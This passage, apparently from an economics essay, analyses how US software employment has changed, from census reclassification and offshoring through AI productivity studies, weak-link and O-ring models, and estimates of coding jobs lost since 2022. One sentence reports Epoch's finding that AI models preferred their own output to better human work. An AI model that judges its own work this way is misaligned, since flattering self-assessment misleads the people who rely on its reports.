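Workforce figures from before and after a change in definition can't be compared to measure growth. The 1970 figure drops from 765,000 to 450,000 solely because the definition changes. The 2022 figure includes some scientists and mathematicians but leaves out IT managers and support specialists.

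The figures for the long middle period are partly estimates, because Beckhusen assigned fixed fractions of old occupations to new ones to make the years comparable. For example, the number of network architects in 2000 is 26 percent of one older occupation plus 2 percent of another.

IT is also a much broader category than software. The National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001) counts people who train users, write documentation and manage systems as IT workers. In 2014 developers, programmers and web developers made up only 39 percent of the people employed in IT. With systems analysts, who work out what a system should do, they numbered about 2.3 million. The nearest equivalent in 1970 is the 276,000 programmers and systems analysts in Critchlow and colleagues' figures. By this rough measure the software workforce grew about eightfold in 44 years,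 while the whole labour force roughly doubled.

### Where the programmers went

The census first listed software engineers in about 2000, so only from then on can the statistics show the decades-long fall in programmers and rise in developers that people often describe. In 1985, someone who both designed and coded programs was counted as a programmer or a systems analyst.

The measured fall in programmer employment depends on whether the government surveys employers or households. In the employer survey, the number of programmers dropped from about 530,000 in 2000 to 300,000 in 2014 and 130,000 in 2022, while the number of developers rose from about 640,000 in 2000 to 1.5 million in 2022. Household surveys show little sign of a collapse in programmer numbers. Beckhusen's percentages imply about 440,000 programmers in 2014, and Crane and Soto's imply about 455,000 in 2022. These figures come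 from two different household surveys, which could hide a modest fall, but probably not the drop of more than half that the employer survey shows over the same period.

Relabelling is the most likely reason for the difference. When a company renames its programmers "software engineers", the employer survey will tend to count them as developers, even if their work hasn't changed. In household surveys, officials assign each person's occupation using both their job title and a short description of their work. Crane and Soto compared the descriptions people gave in 2018 and found that developers' duties closely resembled programmers'. One person classed as a developer had described their work as "computer programmer".

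If relabelling explains nearly all of the 170,000 drop in the employer survey after 2014, it accounts for about two-fifths of the 400,000 programmer jobs lost since 2000. The share is probably higher, because companies were also renaming jobs before 2014. But relabelling can't explain the combined growth of the two occupations. Even if every lost programmer job had been relabelled as a developer job, that would account for less than half of the increase in developers.

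That leaves up to 230,000 lost programming jobs to be explained by offshoring, automation, earlier relabelling and the collapse of the technology bubble. Offshoring could account for a large share. Programmers mainly do work that someone has already specified in writing, which is easier to send abroad than work that depends on talking to customers. India's software and business-services industry grew from a few hundred thousand workers in 2000 to about five million in 2022, although many of them answer calls or process paperwork. The timing fits, since the industry was expanding quickly when the number of US programmers first fell.

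Open-source libraries were spreading in the same years as offshoring and replaced some of the same routine code. The US employment counts show the same loss whether a contractor in Bangalore or a free library replaced a job, so they can't separate the two causes. If offshoring was the main cause, the US figures also understate how much the world's software workforce grew.

### Jobs that disappeared

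In 1970 the largest computer occupation was keypunch operator. About 300,000 people, two in every five computer workers, typed data and programs onto punched cards. Critchlow and colleagues projected that the number of operators would fall to 235,000 by 1980 as terminals let people enter data directly. The job eventually disappeared along with the cards. Data entry keyers, who typed into computers, grew in number at first. Crane and Soto find that the occupation was in decline from the 1990s, possibly because of the internet and offshoring.

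Beckhusen's series leaves out keypunch operators because the 2010 definition of IT doesn't include them, which makes job growth look larger than it was. IT employment grew tenfold between 1970 and 2014 under that definition, but about sixfold when measured from the 765,000 people who held computer jobs in 1970. Even with that growth, a keypunch operator who lost a job in 1980 could not necessarily become a systems analyst.

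Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because new technology removed the need for the service. Their count covers only occupations that existed in 1950, so it excludes jobs that computers created and later eliminated, such as coding clerk.

### Bank tellers and hidden losses

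An occupation can also lose work to a machine without shrinking. Cash machines took over much of what US bank tellers did, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat for decades after 1980. People often cite tellers as proof that automation doesn't have to reduce employment.

Crane and Soto tested this by splitting the growth of an occupation into two parts:

growth of the occupation = Σ s × (g_occ − g_ind) + Σ s × g_ind

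Here, s is the share of the occupation's workers who are in a given industry, g_occ is the occupation's growth in that industry, and g_ind is the industry's overall growth. The second sum is how much the occupation would have grown if it had kept its share of each industry's jobs. The first is how much it gained or lost because those shares changed.

In Crane and Soto's data, covering 1980 to 2012, tellers' share of bank employment fell, but banks grew enough to offset the loss. Had tellers kept their share, their numbers would have grown dramatically. Suppose all tellers work in banks, which grow from 500 to 700 staff but still employ 100 tellers. At their original share, there would be 140 tellers, so industry growth added 40 teller jobs and the falling share removed 40.

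We can't tell from the calculation whether cash machines also caused some of the growth in banking. They encouraged banks to open more branches by making each one cheaper to run, but changes in regulation also encouraged banks to open more. If the machines caused most of the expansion, they created many of the jobs that replaced the lost ones, but if regulation caused it, tellers benefited from a coincidence. Teller employment has since fallen well below its peak as customers have moved to online banking.

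By contrast, the number of people who program machine tools in factories grew rapidly, even though employment in the industries that hired them was flat or falling. Computer-controlled machines automated metal cutting but created a need for people to program them, so a new technology can raise an occupation's share of the work as well as lower it.

Crane and Soto's figures for coders before ChatGPT mildly resemble the teller pattern. Between 2015 and late 2022, coder employment grew by almost 5 percent a year, about 1 percentage point less than if coders had kept pace with other workers in their industries. The gap was 2.4 points in the industries that relied most on coders, while elsewhere coders gained slightly on other workers. Their graph shows actual coder employment tracking this hypothetical level until the pandemic, so the gap may have more to do with pandemic hiring than with programming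 tools. Still, the industry's rapid growth could have hidden some loss of work to tools long before AI arrived.

### What this history can show about AI

Making programmers much more productive does not necessarily reduce their number. FORTRAN cut the cost of programming to about a quarter of what it had been, and the profession grew. To show that FORTRAN caused the growth, we would need to know how many programmers there would have been without it.

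The spread of computers is the main rival explanation for the growth in programming jobs. According to Paschell and Willis, users had installed about 1,000 medium and large systems by early 1958. Critchlow and colleagues put the number of electronic computers, including smaller machines, at over 100,000 by the early 1970s. Each new machine needed programs, and falling hardware prices would have brought in many customers even if programmers had kept writing machine code. But cheap hardware and better languages also depended on each other. Few companies would have bought a computer if programming it by hand cost several times as much as the machine. The tools probably helped create jobs, but nobody can tell how many from these totals.

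Counting the job growth after each tool as a separate piece of evidence is also misleading, because compilers, fourth-generation languages, packages and cloud services all arrived during one long expansion in which computers moved from laboratories to offices, homes and phones. If that expansion caused most of the job growth, then growth that continued through seven tools is no better evidence about the effect of an eighth than growth that continued through one.

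AI differs from earlier tools in ways that could help or hurt employment. Unlike a compiler, a coding agent can fill in rules that its user never stated, so it can take over some of the work that moved from coding clerks to programmers to developers as those tools improved. In 1958, Backus expected progress in mechanising thought to let people request programs "with increasing ease and brevity".

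For now, agents also create work that a good compiler doesn't, because they are free to make decisions. Ryckman recalls that early FORTRAN users enjoyed reading the compiler's output, to marvel at it or question whether it made sense. Developers today rarely read machine code, because they trust compilers to translate correctly. In the 1957 example, the programmer traced the program's incorrect output to a FORTRAN statement and rewrote that statement, not the machine instructions beneath it. Developers who use agents often still read the code, because it may not match what they asked for. If agents became as dependable as compilers, much of that work would disappear as well.

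AI may also keep improving long after a compiler would have levelled off. FORTRAN's fourfold gain came mostly at once, and demand then had years to catch up. If AI doubled each developer's output every three years, software output would have to grow by 26 percent a year to keep the number of developers steady. Bessen estimates that software output has grown by about 9.3 percent a year since 2003.

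## Whether human work still limits how much software gets made

Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopt AI coding tools make 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more software releases. Employment forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used. If output per developer rose by 180 percent and labour were the only cost, employment would fall by 40 percent at a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and rise by 67 percent at an elasticity of 1.5. If output per developer rose by 30 percent, employment would fall by 12 percent at the lower elasticity and rise by 14 percent at the higher one.

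Customers pay for software that works, so the smaller figure is closer to the one that belongs in the employment formula. It also suggests that people's work at some later stage is limiting production. If so, an employer who wants more software has to hire more people for that stage or find a tool that speeds it up.

### Timing developers with and without AI

The first studies timed developers on single tasks. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers using GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server in 56 percent less time than those without it. Cui and colleagues found a smaller gain in field experiments at three companies, where autocomplete made developers about 26 percent more productive, according to a summary by Demirer and colleagues.

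By contrast, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI in a trial from early 2025, according to METR's (2026) account of its follow-up. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now needed 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 newcomers needed 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

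METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI no longer wanted to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used assumptions that deliberately favour high speedups and estimated a speedup of about 20 percent.

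Even exact timings of tasks would not show how much more value people produce, because AI changes which tasks they choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long and that the project barely needs. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. These are opinions from an unrepresentative sample, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value.

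### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked the extra work through to release, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's Copilot usage records. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not. The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
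|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | | 30% |

The headline figures of 180 and 30 percent are sums of separate effects. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025, so neither sum measures the change in a single group of developers as they moved from one generation of tools to the next. Agents working alone cannot issue releases, so they add nothing to the 30 percent.

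Developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so comparing their output before and after adoption would exaggerate its effect. The study therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date (or, for some tools, in the same week) and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. The partner's data came from one year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. The output of adopters and partners followed parallel trends before adoption, which supports the comparison. However, the estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed for developers between the two years.

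### How solid the release figure is

As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool for packaging programs that does not use AI. Docker adopters increased their commits by 23 percent and their releases by 12 percent relative to their partners. Docker itself may have caused some of these increases, so the researchers treat them as an upper limit on what busyness could explain. Subtracting the 23 percent from the 109 percent gain in commits for agents working beside the developer leaves 86 percent.

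The study does not do this subtraction for releases. Doing so leaves a gain of only about 8 percent, which could be no gain at all given the margins of error. The same subtraction leaves gains of 559 percent for lines of code and 43 percent for pull requests, so the gains still shrink from lines of code to pull requests to releases, even though the size of the gain in releases is doubtful.

The averages also give a casual contributor as much weight as a full-time professional. An increase from one commit a week to two counts as a 100 percent gain. Commits rose by 12 percent among the tenth of developers who had made the most commits before adopting an agent, and releases did not rise among the tenth with the most releases. Full-time professionals are probably more common in these groups, so a typical employer's gains may have been smaller than the averages.

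Results also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1 percent among users of GitHub's interactive agent and hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex. The study doesn't establish whether Claude Code was better or attracted developers who would have gained more from any agent.

The study could also miss real output because it counts releases without measuring what is in them. When agents worked beside the developer, pull requests grew so much more than releases that the average release may contain 38 percent more of them. A team that ships on the first of every month would show no gain even if it built twice as much. But the count can be too high, because it includes releases issued by anyone on the projects a developer has recently worked on, and adopters worked on more projects.

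Data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing to software teams, show a similar gap. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, CircleCI analysed 28 million runs of its customers' build and test systems and found that overall activity had risen 59 percent. But the median team's activity on the main branch, where finished changes end up, fell 7 percent.

### Why unlimited code adds so little

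Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which people at each stage combine what arrives from the previous stage with work of their own, such as review. Suppose AI multiplies the code arriving at one stage by C, while the people there can do H times as much work as before. Output from that stage changes by the factor

[θ × C^ρ + (1 − θ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

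Here θ is the weight of the incoming code, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that code and the human work. At the estimated σ of 0.25, ρ is −3. With equal weights, the factor becomes

[½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and H stays at 1, the first term falls from 0.5 to 0.0625 and output rises by 21 percent. If code increases tenfold, the first term falls to 0.0005 and output rises by 26 percent. With unlimited code, the term falls to zero and output is (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. The first doubling therefore brings most of the gain that more code could bring. This limit depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, unlimited code could double output, and at 0.75 it could multiply output by eight.

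Code passes through five such steps between lines and releases. Demirer and colleagues estimated the parameters by finding the values that best reproduced how the gains from autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, shrank across these steps. They found a σ of about 0.25 and a θ of about 0.75. With these values, autocomplete's 228 percent increase in code raises releases by 9.1 percent, and unlimited code would raise them by 9.5 percent. If the model is right, the autocomplete of 2022 had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster writing alone can bring.

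That conclusion rests on only six measurements and a model that assumes the same two parameters at every step, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They also hold the human work at each stage fixed, although developers who spend less time writing code can spend more on review. If the time saved let them do 40 percent more of the later work, the limit in the one-stage example would rise from 26 percent to 76 percent.

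### When AI reaches the later stages

Output rises much faster once H can increase too. The table continues the one-stage example with equal weights.

| | Later work unchanged | Twice as much later work | Ten times as much later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of code | no change | +21% | +26% |
| Ten times as much code | +26% | +151% | +900% |
| Unlimited code | +26% | +152% | +1,160% |

When code is plentiful, output grows in proportion to the work that comes after coding. An employer can double that work by doubling the staff who do it, or by giving the current staff a tool that makes them twice as productive. Both raise output equally, but only hiring creates jobs. The weak-link result therefore supports the case for workforce growth only while hiring is the cheaper option.

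Agents already seem to help with more than writing code. The next table shows the predicted effect of agents working beside the developer if they changed only the number of lines of code, based on the parameters fitted to autocomplete.

| | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, measured | Agents, predicted | Agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
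| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Agents increased output by more than predicted at every stage, with increases more than three times the prediction for files, commits and pull requests and about twice the prediction for releases. Agents working alone raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, which makes sense because they open pull requests themselves. The release figures are doubtful for the same reason as before, because Docker's effect is about as large as the difference between 9 and 20 percent.

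*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* shows that firms can benefit from giving AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps around it. For example, if agents write code and open pull requests, a firm might also let them handle the review comments, even if a person would give better answers. The paper finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

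Demirer's advice to companies is compatible with either more or fewer jobs. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer regards smaller teams as an obvious first step. A company can then move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software, or keep all its developers and run more teams on more projects.

### What the remaining work is worth

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model what happens to workers when AI takes over some of their tasks and the rest still have to be done well. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works.

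In a simplified version, a developer has ten hours to design and write a program. The quality of each task equals the number of hours spent on it, and the program's value is the two qualities multiplied together. Five hours on each task gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If an agent writes the code at quality 4, slightly worse than the developer's, the developer can spend all ten hours on the design, and the value rises to 4 × 10 = 40. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time towards the remaining tasks the "focus" mechanism.

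A better agent also makes the developer's time more valuable. If the agent writes code at quality 8, the product is worth 80, and an extra hour of design adds 8, compared with about 5 before automation. With the weaker agent, an extra hour would have added only 4, so the developer's time becomes more valuable only if the agent is good enough. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when only some tasks are automated. They also argue that when an occupation's tasks are complements, indices of how many of those tasks AI can do will overstate job losses.

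The developer in the example loses much of this advantage if the agent learns to design at quality 8 as well. The product is then worth 64 without the developer and 80 with them, so an employer would pay at most 16 for those ten hours. The change may come suddenly, because firms in the model may find it worthwhile to automate several tasks together but not one at a time. A job could therefore survive years of steady AI progress intact and then mostly disappear in a single reorganisation.

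Whether firms then want more developers still depends on demand for the additional software.

### More apps, but no more use

App stores offer a rare chance to see whether anyone uses the additional software. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four of them:

- On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026.
- On Google Play, they had fallen from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026.
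- In the Chrome Web Store, new browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, saw no acceleration.

For the first three stores, the study also totaled how much use each month's new products attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. The totals for Apple and Google were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024, while Chrome's continued an earlier decline. The share of new iPhone and iPad apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

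These figures don't rule out the possibility that people are switching to new apps that suit them better, although Demirer and colleagues think they do. The share of new Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from about 21 to 14 percent, but the number of new apps at least doubled, so the number that found a small audience probably rose even though total use did not. Some of those users may have found an app that suits them better than anything available before.

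The results are still a reason to doubt that automated coding will create jobs in consumer software, because a developer whose app has nine users can't afford to hire anyone. Either the additional apps are worse or people have trouble finding them, and the data don't show which. Agents had also been in wide use for barely a year, which may be too short for good new products to catch on.

None of this measures the price elasticity of demand. Many apps were free before AI, so cheaper development could not make them cheaper for users. The stores also leave out most business software, such as hospital scheduling systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more room for growth in business software.

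### How fast the limits are moving

The GitHub data end in March 2026 and cover people who had adopted agents by December 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models. Within that period, the gain in commits among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete's effect, by contrast, did not grow during 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute the growth more to better models than to developers' practice with the tools.

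How quickly the gap between code and releases narrows depends partly on whether the people responsible for a program would accept an agent's code. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests and found that they would not merge many changes that pass a popular benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also approved only 68 percent of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so 100 percent approval is too high a bar for AI.

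Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark built around the same question. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests of an agent's change with a maintainer's written criteria, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

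When the FrontierCode benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model scored about 13 percent on its hardest tasks, according to Latent Space's *FrontierCode* (2026). On FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's November comparison. The difference between the two scores does not measure progress, because they come from different versions and sets of tasks. A model with the newer score would still leave developers a lot to correct, at least on tasks that Cognition chose for their difficulty.

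Epoch AI tests models on work its staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects. In February 2026, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over to it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, the best models averaged 65 percent on a larger set of tasks. In Hong's November results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though no model met the standard for employees on any task.

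O-ring theory can explain how the average was 82 percent when no task was up to standard. If a report has a sound analysis but misses the main finding, someone still has to notice the omission and fix it, and may need to repeat much of the analysis to do so. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which gives companies a reason to keep people as reviewers for now.

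## What has happened to total developer employment since 2022

Bessen counts a record 2.5 million US developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than in 2022. Crane and Soto estimate that about 500,000 more coding jobs would have existed if growth had not slowed for reasons specific to coders. Both figures can be right, because only Crane and Soto compare the present with a counterfactual, and because the two analyses count different people.

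### A record and a slowdown

The number of developers has grown in both official surveys. In the employer survey, it rose from about 1.5 million in 2022 to 1.69 million in May 2025. In the household survey, it rose from about 2.2 million to an average of 2.25 million in 2025. Bessen's figure almost certainly comes from the household survey, because it is far above the employer count.

February's record is 11 percent above the household survey's 2025 average, and an occupation this large rarely grows that fast. A single month's sample is noisy, and Crane and Soto point out that the survey adopts new population estimates every January without revising earlier months, which can create an artificial jump. The increase since 2022 is probably real but smaller than 400,000. Lemire (2026) makes a safer comparison in *The data does not show mass unemployment* and finds that developers made up a larger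 share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021.

Crane and Soto's data end in January 2026, a month before the record. Developers made up only a little over a third of the 5.7 million "coders" they counted in late 2022. Employment in the whole group grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards, a total gain of fewer than 200,000 jobs since late 2022. If developers alone gained 400,000, the other coding occupations must have lost over 200,000 between them. Programmers account for some of that loss, since the household figures suggest their number fell from about 455,000 in 2022 to 381,000 in 2025.

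### Building the counterfactual

To separate coders' own losses from their industries' troubles, Crane and Soto used the same split that they applied to bank tellers. Suppose 60 percent of coders work for software contractors, whose other staff grow by 5 percent, and 40 percent work for banks, whose other staff grow by 1 percent. If coders had kept pace with their colleagues, their number would have grown by

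0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 percent

If it grew by only 1 percent, coders fell 2.4 points behind. Crane and Soto leave coders out when they measure each industry's growth, so that a cut in coders does not also lower the benchmark. They repeat the calculation every month from 2015 and chain the results into an index, Z. They then fit this equation to the gap between actual coder employment, e, and the index:

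ln e − ln Z = α + β₁ × Post + β₂ × t + β₃ × Post × t

Here t is time, and Post is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₂ is the rate at which coders' relative employment was changing before ChatGPT, and β₃ is how much that rate changed afterward. Crane and Soto estimate β₃ at −3.2 percent a year. The estimate is −3.0 percent if they drop the pandemic months and −4.4 percent if they drop 2022 and 2023.

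Comparing the regressions with and without the index shows how much of the slowdown came from industry growth. An industry counts as coding-intensive if more than a tenth of its workers are coders. All figures are in percent a year, and some totals don't match exactly because of rounding.

| | All industries | Coding-intensive industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder growth before ChatGPT | 4.9 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
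| Coder growth after | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Change | −3.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Part due to industry growth | −0.7 | −2.7 | +1.0 |
| Part specific to coders | −3.2 | −3.6 | −3.0 |

The shortfall of 500,000 jobs comes from applying a rate of 3 percent a year for three years to a starting total of 5.7 million. Crane and Soto warn against reading it as the number of jobs that AI eliminated from the economy. Many would-be coders found work in other occupations, some of which may now use coding skills, and the estimate leaves out any jobs that AI created by making the economy more productive.

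### How firm the estimate is

As a placebo test, Crane and Soto ran the same analysis on the fifth of the workforce least exposed to AI. If something in the wider economy had distorted the results, these workers should also have fallen behind after 2022. They did not in the main version, where their change of +0.3 points a year was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the analysis left out 2022 and 2023, the placebo group slowed by about 1 point, compared with 4.4 for coders.

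The placebo results also cast doubt on the benchmark index. Even before ChatGPT, employment in the low-exposure group was falling behind its index by 3.9 percent a year, which seems implausibly fast. The index probably drifts upwards because it averages noisy monthly growth rates. Suppose two industries each have 100 workers and equal weight. By chance, the survey measures 110 and 90 one month and 100 and 100 the next. The average growth rate is zero in the first month and 1 percent in the second, so the index rises by 1 percent even though employment hasn't changed.

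A steady drift would cancel out of β₃, but the drift may have changed. The regressions imply that the index for coding-intensive industries rose by 5.8 percent a year after ChatGPT, but in the much larger payroll survey, a similar group of industries shrank by 1 percent a year. Those industries had grown by about 4 percent a year before, so their growth slowed by roughly 5 points, compared with 6.2 points for the coders in them, which leaves 1 to 1.5 points specific to coders. In other industries, coder growth slowed by 2 points while growth in private employment as a whole slowed by about half a point, which leaves about 1.5 points. This check is crude, but at 1.5 points a year the shortfall would be about 250,000 jobs, half of Crane and Soto's figure.

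The timing of the slowdown also makes it harder to attribute to AI. Crane and Soto used a statistical test that looks for breaks in a trend without dates chosen in advance. It found breaks in October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022, the last of these five months before ChatGPT. GitHub launched Copilot that June, but a new autocomplete tool could hardly have slowed employment across the country within weeks. Crane and Soto think the test merged two breaks into the June 2022 one, the first from the end of the pandemic and the second after ChatGPT. In their graph, the gap widens substantially only in mid-2024, which would fit employers waiting to see how good the tools became.

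The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25 percent smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. Halving or doubling the group gave similar results. They think this supports their original definition, which they chose to be large enough to measure and narrow enough to show an effect. That reading is generous, because if AI caused the slowdown, a narrower group of people who code more should have shown a larger effect, although a smaller sample would also make that effect harder to detect.

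Excluding software developers did not change the results much. This shows that the slowdown doesn't depend on how official statistics classify developers, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from other occupations. The estimate is therefore better evidence about coding jobs in general than about developers.

Pay has not visibly fallen. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, though a shift towards experienced staff could hide one. Advertised pay for software jobs rose by 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed.

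### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

Several things besides AI changed for software employers in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, which made it more expensive to pay developers now for products that might earn money years later. People were also going back to shops and restaurants after the pandemic, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta.

Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) reports that tech job postings peaked in early 2022 at more than double their February 2020 level, then fell sharply through the end of 2023 as interest rates rose. Much of the decline therefore can't be a response to ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI displacement story premature in *The Trouble with Timing*, and the early fall in postings is a good reason for caution.

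Crane and Soto's index is meant to remove the effect of interest rates, but it works only if an industry under pressure cuts all its occupations by the same proportion. They call this assumption a reasonable approximation and do not formally test it. The assumption could easily fail for software. A bank facing higher borrowing costs can postpone its new mobile app for a year but still needs tellers, so its developer jobs would fall relative to its other jobs even without AI.

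Overhiring is a well-supported explanation for the slowdown at software companies. Payroll employment at software publishers grew by 8.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 10.4 percent a year from then until October 2022, and has barely changed since. Crane and Soto compared growth across industries before and after 2020 and found that later growth in the coding-intensive ones was exactly what their earlier growth would predict. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, also partly blames overstaffing after the pandemic for weak tech hiring, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

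It is less clear that overhiring explains why coder employment lagged behind that of their colleagues. Coder employment had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, so there was no obvious surplus of coders. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* reports that banking was the only other sector where postings came close to doubling in 2022. By 2025, banking and finance postings were 7 percent below their 2020 level, while software postings were 34 percent below. In banking, a similar boom was followed by a much smaller drop, though banks may also have been less affected by interest rates and AI.

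The tax explanation concerns a 2017 law that, from 2022, stopped US companies from deducting the full cost of research, which usually includes developers' salaries, in the year they spent the money. They had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years instead. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developer pay made no cash profit, but could deduct at most $200,000 of that pay in the first year and owed tax on the rest. The change affects developers more than their colleagues, so the index does not remove its effect.

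Studies of the tax change disagree. Crane and Soto cite one that found lower research spending and another, covering more firms and years, that found no fall in research inside companies. They also find a slowdown among coders outside the coding-intensive industries, where the change should have mattered less, and treat this as some evidence that the tax change doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, so any damage should have started to fade since then.

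### Cuts made in anticipation

Employers may also have slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a manager who thinks an AI agent will be able to do a job two years from now may leave it vacant today. Crane and Soto therefore don't treat slower growth as proof that AI had already made coders more productive.

A *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, suggests that companies commonly cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Of those surveyed, 21 percent had made large headcount reductions for this reason, and another 39 percent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they were already using. The survey was not limited to software, where companies adopted AI earlier.

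In this case AI still caused the job losses, but through managers' expectations of what the tools would do. Employers will have to fill the vacancies if the tools fall short. If the tools meet those expectations, some of the job losses from automation have already happened.

AI companies have also created some coding jobs, but too few to change the totals. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, many of them not coders. Multiplying that figure by six to allow for start-ups and the AI groups at other large companies still gives less than 2 percent of US coders.

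### Does unemployment show an effect?

Studies of AI's effect on unemployment have produced conflicting results. In 2025, the trade publication CFO Dive reported that two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had found "a striking correlation" between AI's prevalence in an occupation and the rise in unemployment since 2022, especially in technology. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found that unemployment had risen slightly less among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the fifth least exposed (0.85 points).

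The Stanford comparison is a good argument against mass displacement across the economy, but a weak test of what happened to coders, who make up less than 4 percent of workers and less than a fifth of the most exposed group. Unemployment figures also don't capture the people Crane and Soto's estimate is about. A coder who becomes a product manager is employed, and a graduate who never gets a first coding job does not count as an unemployed coder.

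### Layoffs blamed on AI

Some companies have said outright that AI let them cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three well-known cases from 2026:

- Block, which makes Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller and flatter teams possible. The company had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. A data scientist who turned down a 75 percent raise to stay said AI had brought "very limited gains in productivity".
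- Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and the company had lost money every full year since it went public in 2017. The cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented reality division, whereas cuts driven by AI would more likely have hit programmers throughout the company.
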